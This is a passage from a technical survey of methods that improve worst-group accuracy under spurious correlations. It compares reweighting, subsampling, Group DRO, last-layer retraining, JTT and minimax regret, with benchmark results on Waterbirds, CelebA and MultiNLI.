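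They illustrated the point with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With no penalty or a weak one, average-loss training, upweighting and Group DRO all converged to the same linear model. With a penalty 100 times stronger than the weak one, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed.

Changing the loss function is another way to keep weights effective as margins grow. Zhai and colleagues point to earlier work on losses that fall off as a power of the margin, roughly 1/*m*<sup>α</sup>, instead of exponentially. If all margins grow by a factor *R*, every term of the weighted loss shrinks by the same factor *R*<sup>α</sup>, so an example with 62 times the weight of another keeps its advantage however large the margins become.

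These results describe the end point of training, and the last layers that Hill and colleagues studied approached it extremely slowly. But weighting can fail long before that point, as it did for the large CelebA models of 2020.

Recent methods still use weights, but tune their strength. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) varies an exponent that controls how heavily training oversamples rare groups. Raising the exponent from a low value generally improved worst-group accuracy on the image datasets Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. Very high values made training unstable and could cause the model to overfit the few, often repeated examples from rare groups.

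*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that gives each example its own weight. On a scale where 1 means no reweighting, the weights on Waterbirds averaged 6.3 in one rare group and 10.2 in the other, compared with inverse-frequency weights of 6.5 and 21.4. Weights also varied within groups. For example, a waterbird against a mixture of land and water received more weight than one on open water.

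Upweighting is a reasonable choice when the model is too small to fit all the data, or when a strong regularization penalty or early stopping keeps it from doing so. It uses every example and needs little extra code, but it requires a validation set with enough rare examples to show when worst-group accuracy starts to fall.

### Discarding data instead

Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others. On CelebA this leaves four groups of 1,387 pictures, or 3.4 percent of the training set. Unlike weighting, subsampling changes which examples the model has to fit, and therefore changes the maximum-margin classifier.

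In the earlier example with 950 common and 50 rare examples, training favored the cue because the cue-based classifier had the smaller squared norm, 201 compared with about 460. Subsampling leaves 50 common and 50 rare examples, so the cue is wrong half the time. A classifier that doesn't use the core feature then has to memorize every example, which takes a squared norm of 100. The core-based classifier has fewer examples to memorize than before and needs a squared norm of only about 47, so training favors the core feature.

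In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling on the same kinds of models that they had used to study model size:

| CelebA | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, upweighting | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large model, subsampling | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Large models trained with upweighting had worst-group errors above 60 percent. With subsampling, larger models did better on average and in the worst group, on CelebA, Waterbirds and simulated data. Byrd and Lipton had seen the same contrast in their cat and dog experiments. Removing examples from one class clearly changed the network's predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate for the imbalance did not rebalance them.

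Resampling with early stopping is partly a form of subsampling, as Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Suppose training draws equally from the four CelebA groups, with replacement, until it has made as many draws as there are training pictures. Those draws will include each blond man about 29 times on average, but only about 43 percent of the dark-haired women. If training stops soon afterwards, it never uses many of the common examples. Longer training uses nearly all of them, so this similarity to subsampling disappears.

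### How the simple methods compare

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on four benchmarks. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. To upweight, they drew examples from each class or group equally often. They chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column gives the drop in the mean when they considered only weakly regularized models, which have a small penalty and no early stopping.

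| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Drop with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Upweighting classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 6.5 |
| Subsampling classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 8.5 |
| Upweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 12.0 |
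| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 10.3 |

Subsampling groups came within 1.7 points of Group DRO on average and was the only method that barely depended on regularization. It took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for Group DRO and 33 for upweighting groups.

Average-loss training reached 79.7 percent on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments but only 47.8 percent in the 2019 comparison. Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, including the learning rate and batch size, so part of the advantage that other papers report for special methods may come from poorly tuned baselines. On MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly better than average-loss training, whereas in 2019 it did slightly worse.

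Group DRO still led by 8.4 points on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the negation cue applies to so few sentences. To do well, a model has to learn much more about each sentence pair, and it needs the data that subsampling discards or that upweighting hardly uses before training stops. Group DRO can raise a group's weight only as far as that group's loss requires. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the group sizes.

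They advised trying subsampling first. That is sensible when the cue dominates the data and the smallest group is large enough to train on, especially for a large pretrained model. On Waterbirds, subsampling worked well with just 224 pictures, but the network had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection. Networks that start from random weights may need far more. Group DRO is the better choice when the cue is mild, when groups differ greatly in difficulty, or when the task needs most of the data.

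*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from changing sources, still lists resampling and reweighting among its methods. It describes them as recommended in practice because they are fast and have no settings of their own to tune. However, upweighting still needs some tuning, because its success depends heavily on ordinary settings such as the penalty and the stopping time.

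Group labels for balancing need not be perfect. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that rebalancing Waterbirds using automatically detected rare examples raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, even though the detector flagged about twice as many pictures as there were rare ones. Giving extra weight to a common example by mistake does little harm, but missing a rare one leaves it without the extra weight that rebalancing is meant to provide. The result comes from one dataset and a single run.

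### Retraining only the last layer

Discarding most of the data before training leaves the network fewer examples from which to learn about birds or faces. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer method mentioned earlier, avoids this by learning features from the full dataset and using balanced data only to retrain the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

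The method works in four steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data with average loss.
2. Remove its last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction, and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data and subsample the groups to equal size.
4. Fit a new last layer to these data by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of many features to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights so that they could use more of the held-out data.

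They first tested whether ordinary networks learn the core feature at all. They trained pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain gray:

| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
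| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks could recognize the birds almost equally well in all three cases, even after training without any mismatched pictures. They failed on ordinary pictures because the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Retraining that layer corrected most of the problem:

| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
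| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On MultiNLI, DFR came within three points of the 77.7 percent that Group DRO had reached in 2019, well ahead of upweighting and subsampling.

Most of Group DRO's benefit on the tasks tested so far seems to come from how the last layer combines features, rather than from learning better features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared networks before and after retraining their last layers on balanced data (DFR). On Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8 to 91.1 percent for average-loss training, but left Group DRO with early stopping almost unchanged, at 90.0 percent compared with 90.6 before. Across six image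 and text datasets, no group-robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining. The choice of pretrained network mattered more. With a stronger one, average-loss training followed by DFR reached 97 percent on Waterbirds and 92 percent on CelebA.

In 2025, Hill and colleagues examined why retraining works, since earlier studies had reported gains even from unbalanced held-out data. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5 to 100 percent of that of the common ones, separately for each of the two training stages, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. On unbalanced data with the usual group proportions, it gave no significant improvement on any of four benchmarks. The benefit thus comes from balance, and the two-stage procedure can provide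 it with a small dataset.

In the same study, upweighting the rarer class while training the whole network gave very poor worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Retraining only the last layer on class-balanced data then raised it to about the level of the best class-balancing method.

DFR is a good choice when somebody already has a trained network and a modest held-out set with group labels. Fitting the last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image collections. Kirichenko and colleagues got much worse results when they reused training data instead of held-out examples, perhaps because the network had already fitted the training data.

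Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with composite images in which a simple digit, the cue, appeared above a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the retrained last layer could not classify the vehicles well. When the digit didn't match the label in 1 percent of the images, the network learned the vehicles and retraining recovered nearly all the accuracy that was possible. Even a few training images in which the cue fails can therefore help the network learn the feature, although the original classifier may still depend on the cue.

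A network may also learn a core feature and lose it before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that DFR could improve worst-group accuracy on medical images but left the classifier susceptible to spurious cues. If accuracy in the rare groups stays low after the last layer is retrained on well-balanced data, the next step is to use earlier layers or retrain the whole network.

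## What can be done when nobody has labelled the rare environments?

Group DRO, balancing and last-layer retraining all need group labels for at least some of the data. Someone has to know what the cue is and check examples for it, which takes a lot of work for a large dataset and is impossible if nobody has noticed the cue. Several methods instead look for the rare group among the examples a model gets wrong, because a model that has learned only the cue gets the common examples right and the rare ones, where the cue fails, wrong.

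Garg and colleagues calculate how much these errors reveal. Suppose there are two labels, the cue fails in a share *F* of examples, and the model's prediction matches the cue with probability 1 − ε. The model then misclassifies a fraction ε of the common examples and 1 − ε of the rare ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{rare}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)F}{(1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon(1-F)}.$$

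With *F* = 0.05, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, rare examples make up 72 percent of the errors. The errors become less informative as failures become rarer. For the same ε, rare examples make up 33 percent of the errors if the cue fails in 1 percent of examples, and 5 percent if it fails in 0.1 percent.

Wrong labels have the same effect as a larger ε. If the model always follows the cue but a random 2 percent of the labels are wrong, 28 percent of the examples it gets wrong are common ones with wrong labels.

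### Just Train Twice

The best-known method of this kind comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). It has four steps:

1. Train a network on average loss for a limited number of epochs, *T*.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
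4. Train a second network on this set with average loss.

The first network's training must stop early, because a network that fits every training example has an empty error set. If it stops too early, however, the network's errors give little information about the cue. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when *T*, the number of training epochs for the first network, was between 40 and 60, and lower outside that range.

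| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Learning from Failure is an earlier method that trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one. Only Group DRO used group labels for the training set. Averaged over the four datasets, JTT closed 75 percent of the gap between average-loss training and Group DRO. Its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 points below the best method's on each dataset, with a mean difference of 4.2 points. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence for finding groups through errors because, as Liu and colleagues note, balancing the labels alone does about as well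 as Group DRO there.

The error set on Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its approximate composition follows from the figures that Liu and colleagues give for each group:

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% |

More than half of JTT's error set on Waterbirds consists of waterbirds on water, where the background cue is correct. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassifies these pictures because waterbirds are the less common class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 percent, but replacing every picture in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT's benefit on Waterbirds therefore comes mainly from changing the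 mix of groups and depends little on which pictures represent each group.

### Upweighting whatever has a high loss

CVaR DRO, named after conditional value at risk, also trains without group labels. At each step it minimizes the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest current loss. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, this mean can't be lower than the worst-group loss, so when it is small, every group's loss is small too.

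The highest-loss examples often belong to groups other than the worst one. On CelebA, the best value of α was 0.00852, which selects 1,387 examples, exactly the number of blond men in the training set. Yet the selection included only 13 percent of the blond men, compared with nearly 95 percent for JTT's larger error set. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the selected examples fluctuated between 1 and 10 percent during training.

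An example can have a high loss because the cue fails, because the picture is blurred, or because its label is wrong. Early in training, cue failure may be the main reason. Once a model has learned a perfect core feature, the rare examples have low losses and the remaining errors are all wrong labels. Recomputing the selection then moves weight from the rare group to the mislabeled examples. JTT also upweights mislabeled examples, but it keeps the rare ones in its error set.

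Liu and colleagues found that frequently updating JTT's error set during the second round of training lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 77.1 percent with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1 percent with updates every 20. It was 86.8 percent with updates every 30 epochs and 88.6 percent with updates every 50, both no worse than with a fixed set.

### Clusters and revealing partitions

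Other methods estimate the missing group labels. GEORGE (2020) trains a network on average loss, clusters its internal representations of the examples, and uses the clusters as the groups for Group DRO. This works if the network represents birds on water differently from birds on land.

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), from 2021, searches for a division of the data that exposes the model's reliance on the cue. Take a trained model *f* and multiply its scores by a number *w*. In a part of the data where the cue always works, raising *w* lowers the loss, because more confidence is justified. Where the cue fails, lowering *w* helps. EIIL looks for the parts *e* that maximize

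$$\sum_e\left(\left.\frac{\partial L_e(w f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^{2},$$

where *L<sub>e</sub>* is the mean loss in part *e*. If the model relies on the cue, separating the examples where it works from those where it fails gives large slopes of opposite sign, and so a high value.

Distances between examples can reveal the rare group as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, analyze nearly the same setting as the four-point task described earlier, with a core feature equal to the label *y* = ±1 and a cue of strength *B* that agrees with the label in a share *p* of examples. They add noise that is unrelated to the label. The average position, or centroid, of the positive class is ((2*p* − 1)*B*, 1), and a rare example of that class sits at (−*B*, 1), leaving out the noise. The rare example is closer to the other class's centroid when

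$$(2p-1)B^2>1.$$

For *p* = 0.95 this requires *B* to exceed 1.05, the same threshold above which the first training step raises the rare group's loss.

Li and colleagues split each class into examples near their own class's centroid and examples nearer another class's centroid. Averaging the means of the two parts with equal weight cancels the cue. They then learn a rescaling of the network's features that moves every example toward its class's balanced average, and retrain the classifier on the rescaled features. They report an average gain of 20 percent in worst-group accuracy over average-loss training, after a few minutes of computation. If the cue is too weak to move any of a class's examples closer to another centroid, the method can't estimate a balanced average for that class.

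Garg and colleagues (2026) build the inferred groups into the classifier, which they call a neural classification tree (NCT). The first round trains an ordinary network. Each class is then split into an "easy" branch for examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. In the next round, the network learns to predict the branch as well as the class, so a two-class task becomes a four-way one. A new picture gets the class of its highest-scoring branch. The process can run for a third round.

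On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82 percent of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch received 74 percent of the waterbirds on land. The easy branches kept 92 percent of the landbirds on land and 90 percent of the waterbirds on water. Garg and colleagues warn that if a common group is large enough, even a low rate of misrouting can make its misrouted examples outnumber a rare group. At these rates, as many as 269 landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set would fall outside their easy branch, compared with 151 landbirds on water in the hard landbird branch.

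| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | none | 63.3% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% | 76.4% |
| NCT | none | 88.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| EIIL | validation | 87.3% | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | training, validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 78.5% |

Most figures other than NCT's come from earlier papers. NCT does well without group labels, but the validation sets of Waterbirds and this version of Colored MNIST are balanced, which makes tuning easier. The CelebA result is more impressive because its validation set is not balanced. On another digit task, where the rare group was eights, NCT did no better than average-loss training (93.7 percent compared with 93.9).

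All these methods assume that the model learns the cue well before the core feature. Joshi, Xue and colleagues tested this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), using two versions of a four-class image dataset. Networks learn the cue quickly in one version and more slowly in the other. With the fast cue, JTT scored 63.5 percent, within 1 point of the 64.4 percent achieved by balancing the true groups. With the slow cue, JTT scored 55.8 percent, 14 points below the 69.9 percent achieved by balancing. Not every method did as badly with the slow cue, as EIIL trailed balancing by only 4 points.

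### Groups that do not match the cue

Inferred groups are often wrong, and the groups that come with a dataset, such as its sources, may have little to do with the cue. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, show how this can defeat Group DRO. Their example has a label and a cue that are each 0 or 1, and two groups:

| Share of examples with label 1 | Group A | Group B |
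|---|---|---|
| Cue is 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Cue is 1 | 100% | 50% |

In group A, examples with cue 1 always have label 1, and those with cue 0 have either label equally often. In group B, examples with cue 0 always have label 0, and those with cue 1 have either label equally often. Suppose both cue values are equally common in each group, and give group A a weight *q* and group B a weight 1 − *q*. Label 1 then has probability *q*/2 when the cue is 0 and (1 + *q*)/2 when it is 1. The difference is ½ for every *q*, so no weighting of these groups makes the cue uninformative. Upweighting group B gives more weight to the useful examples with cue 1 and label 0, but also to the examples with cue 0, where the cue always matches the label.

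Grouping the data by source can still work if the correlation fails in one of the sources. In the hypothetical hospital data described earlier, the fiftieth hospital's images show no drains, so putting all the weight on that hospital makes the drain useless as a cue.

Zhou and colleagues propose a group-conditional objective (GC-DRO), which multiplies each group's weight by a second weight for each example within the group. Examples with the highest losses in their group get a larger second weight. If a group has *n* of the *N* training examples, the fraction that gets the larger weight is

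$$\beta\,\frac{N-n}{N-\beta n},$$

where β is a setting between 0 and 1. This fraction is smaller for larger groups.

They tested this on CelebA with a deliberately unhelpful division into two groups. All the men in the first group had dark hair, as did all the women in the second. The second group contained all 1,387 blond men, 1,387 dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women. With β = 0.1, the setting they used, the formula selects 7 percent of this group, or about 3,600 pictures, which is enough to include every blond man. They also tested MultiNLI and a collection of tweets labelled for abusive language. For the tweets, the mismatched groups were based on dialect alone, ignoring the label.

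| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | MultiNLI | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 40.1% | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Group DRO, matching groups | 86.1% | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Group DRO, mismatched groups | 42.9% | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| GC-DRO, matching groups | 88.8% | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| GC-DRO, mismatched groups | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.4% |

With mismatched groups, Group DRO lost nearly all its advantage over average-loss training, while GC-DRO kept most of its advantage. GC-DRO has some of the same risk as CVaR DRO, because an example can also have a high loss within its group when its label is wrong. Zhou and colleagues also chose their models using the true groups in the validation set, so the experiment doesn't show how GC-DRO performs when nobody knows the true groups.

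### Choosing among trained models

Training without group labels still leaves many settings to choose, such as *T*, λ and the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the gains disappeared:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
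|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker penalties and longer training, which let the network memorize the exceptions. In later work, Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models and found that poorly chosen settings could lower worst-group accuracy by over 70 percent. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even the methods that train without group labels rely on them to choose the final model.

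The validation set can be small, within limits. JTT reached 86.9 percent on Waterbirds with a tenth of the usual validation set, 119 pictures, but 76.0 percent with a twentieth. The number that matters is how many examples the set contains from the rare group. If a model's true accuracy in a group is *p*, an estimate from *n* independent examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

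| Rare-group examples | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 points | 35 points |
| 8 | 11 points | 18 points |
| 50 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 225 | 2 points | 3 points |

If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, a random validation set needs 22,500 examples to contain about 225 from the group.

A model tested on two examples can score only 0, 50 or 100 percent. If one model is right 90 percent of the time in the rare group and another is right 60 percent of the time, and each is tested on two independent examples, the better model scores higher in only 55 percent of cases. They tie in 38 percent, and the worse model scores higher in 7 percent. Searching over many models increases the risk of choosing a bad one, because among 20 models that guess at random, at least one will almost certainly get both examples right.

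In the 2026 reproducibility study described earlier, Delzer and Bender had 200-example validation sets of this kind in eight of nine settings. They chose among corrected models by mean accuracy across the four groups, so one rare picture could change the score by 12.5 points. In one CelebA setting, they compared versions of a method that removes the cue's direction from the signals inside a network. Validation accuracy was highest when they removed it at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when they removed it at the sixth.

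Ordinary validation accuracy would have hidden the problem. In one setting with tissue images from two hospitals, the uncorrected network scored 99 percent on the validation set but 55 percent on a test set with groups of equal size.

Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the groups with SpRAy, which clusters heat maps of the parts of each image that influenced the network's decision. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they mostly drew the cluster boundaries by hand. Even then, they found no usable labels in four of the nine settings. In one of the other five, SpRAy assigned 30 pictures to a rare group that had only ten, and just 20 percent of the assignments were correct. On the CelebA hair-color task, the clusters often followed background color instead of gender. Such errors also affect model selection, because when a group has only two validation examples, one wrong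 label changes half the evidence about it.

When group labels are missing, other measures can replace worst-group accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the accuracy of the worst class, which makes failures in a rare group slightly easier to see. For example, misclassifying every blond man in the CelebA training set lowers average accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers accuracy on blond people by 5.7 points. NCT instead uses the lowest accuracy among the groups it infers.

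Another option is to collect a balanced validation set without labeling the groups. The method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reached 89.3 percent on Waterbirds with no group labels in training or tuning, and 90.9 percent with group labels. The paper attributes this result to the relatively balanced validation set. A validation set with the same 95 percent correlation as the training data would favor models that use the background.

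When validation data are very scarce, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends tuning by overall loss because worst-group loss is too noisy. That advice comes from experiments with algorithms that learn for many groups at once, and it is risky when a strong cue is present. The JTT results show that tuning by overall loss can consistently select the wrong model. Collecting more rare examples for validation is safer than relying on either measure.

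### When there are no errors to find

A method that uses a model's errors to find exceptions to the cue works only if the training data contains exceptions and the model still gets them wrong. If the cue never fails in training, the model's only errors will be on hard or mislabeled examples. A model that has memorized the exceptions may make no errors at all. In seven of Delzer and Bender's nine settings, the uncorrected network had 100 percent training accuracy in every group, so JTT would have found nothing to upweight if it had used those networks in its first stage.

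Memorization is the easier of the two obstacles to get around. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for confident mistakes that each makes on the other's half, which it could not have memorized. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* applies a fixed disturbance to every input after a network has finished training. It flags the examples whose predicted label changes, since predictions change more easily on memorized examples than on those that follow a shared rule. Rebalancing Waterbirds with these flags gave the 80.8 percent worst-group accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 85.8 percent with the true groups.

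If the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious cue, information about them has to come from outside the data. CFKD, the method in Delzer and Bender's comparison that generates altered images, can work even when the rare groups are empty, because the new images are labelled by a teacher who knows the task.

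## When does minimizing the worst group's loss mislead?

Worst-group methods treat a high loss as a sign that a model relies on a cue that fails. But a group can also have a high loss because many of its labels are wrong, and then no change to the model would help. Suppose random errors in about 29 percent of one group's labels keep its logistic loss from falling below 0.6. Another group has clean labels and a loss of 0.4, which would fall to 0.1 if the model stopped using the cue.

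| | Best achievable loss | Loss with the cue | Loss without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy group | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean group | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The worst-group loss is 0.6 with or without the cue, so minimizing it gives no reason to drop the cue. If dropping the cue raised the noisy group's loss even slightly, to 0.61, the worst-group objective would favor keeping it.

Group DRO's weights depend on each group's accumulated loss, so the gap between the noisy and clean groups' weights grows during training. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.01, the noisy group has about 7 times the clean group's weight after 1,000 steps and 400 times after 3,000. By then the clean group has almost no influence on training, even though it is the only group where the model could improve. An overparameterized model can still lower the noisy group's training loss, but only by memorizing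 wrong labels.

Regret avoids this problem by subtracting the part of the loss that no model could remove:

$$\text{Regret}_g(\theta)=L_g(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L_g(\theta').$$

Using the cue gives a regret of 0 in the noisy group and 0.3 in the clean one, while dropping it gives 0 in both. Minimizing the highest regret therefore favors dropping the cue. It would do so even if dropping the cue raised the noisy group's loss to 0.61, because the highest regret would then be 0.01 instead of 0.3.

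### Minimizing regret instead of loss

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes this objective and illustrates it with a small example. The task is to guess the mean of a number, and the loss is the squared error. In one group the number is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5. The only permitted guesses are 0.3 and 0.6.

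| Guess | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Randomness adds 0.25 to the random group's loss for both predictions. Minimizing the highest loss selects 0.6, which is close to the random group's mean but far from the constant group's. Minimizing the highest regret selects 0.3, which is 0.2 from each mean.

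Regret can also lead to a poor choice, as a second example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Here are three models and two groups, with their small constant ε set to 0.01:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing regret selects model B over model C, although B's loss is only 0.01 lower than C's in group 1 and is 0.5 higher in group 2. This happens because regret in group 1 is measured against model A's zero loss, which no acceptable compromise can approach. Agarwal and Zhang say C is arguably the right choice, and suggest that such cases can arise when the groups' best models differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

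To use regret, researchers have to estimate the best achievable loss in each group. Agarwal and Zhang fit a separate model to each group and take its training loss as the estimate. They then alternate between refitting the main model and raising the weights of groups with high estimated regret. But if the separate model is large enough to memorize the noisy group's wrong labels, its training loss is zero. The group's estimated regret is then 0.6, and label noise again drives the objective.

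Measuring the separate model on held-out examples creates the opposite problem. A network trained on only 56 waterbirds on land may do badly on new ones, which makes the best achievable loss look too high and the main model's regret too low. Regret is most useful when there is independent evidence about the noise, such as how often two doctors disagree about the same X-ray.

### Small groups and average performance

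Estimates are least precise in the smallest groups. When the possible test distributions are the groups, the main error term in Agarwal and Zhang's bound is proportional to 1/√*n<sub>g</sub>*, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of examples in the group. In Waterbirds, 1/√*n<sub>g</sub>* is 0.134 for waterbirds on land and 0.017 for landbirds on land. Their basic guarantee applies the largest error term to every group, so one tiny group weakens the guarantee for all groups. A scaled version divides each group's regret by a factor that reflects the group's uncertainty. If a single model is best in every group, the error term for each group in this version depends on that group's own data.

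Taking the maximum over many small groups also tends to overstate how bad the worst group is. Suppose 20 groups each have a true error rate of 10 percent, and a researcher measures each on 50 examples. The highest of the 20 measured rates averages between 18 and 19 percent, even though no group is worse than any other. Group DRO's gradual updates smooth out noise between batches, but they can't correct for a small training group that happens to contain unusual examples.

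Improving accuracy in the worst group may also lower it elsewhere, and whether that is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model. In the tuned CelebA comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO raised accuracy among blond men by 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points, which implies a drop of about 2.4 points over the other three groups combined. If those three groups keep their relative sizes, Group DRO has the higher average accuracy once blond men make up more than about 5 percent of the pictures, compared with 0.85 percent in training. When the worst group's loss comes from noise, worst-group training may bring no gain to offset the lower accuracy elsewhere.

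### Beyond mixtures of the training groups

Group DRO assumes that only the proportions of the training groups change, not the kind of examples within them. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that this assumption is weakest for rare groups, because a few examples may misrepresent the group. Their method also guards against small shifts in the network's internal representation of each example. For a group with *n<sub>g</sub>* training examples, the largest shift allowed is proportional to 1/√*n<sub>g</sub>*, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. They report that existing methods failed when the rare group differed between training and test, even when the only change was a different split of the same dataset.

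Group DRO doesn't always fail under such shifts. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested it on Adult, a census dataset, with a shift in education levels between training and test data. Worst-group accuracy was 8 percent for average-loss training, 56 percent for Group DRO and 61 percent for a method that allows for uncertainty within groups. The 5-point difference between the last two methods is about as large as the reported variation in the results.

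Risk extrapolation tries to prepare a model for environments more extreme than any in training. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from the worst-group objective with environments as the groups. The weights λ<sub>*e*</sub> on the environments still add up to 1, but they may now be negative, down to a limit λ<sub>min</sub>. For *m* environments, the objective is

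$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_eL_e(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eL_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}L_e(\theta).$$

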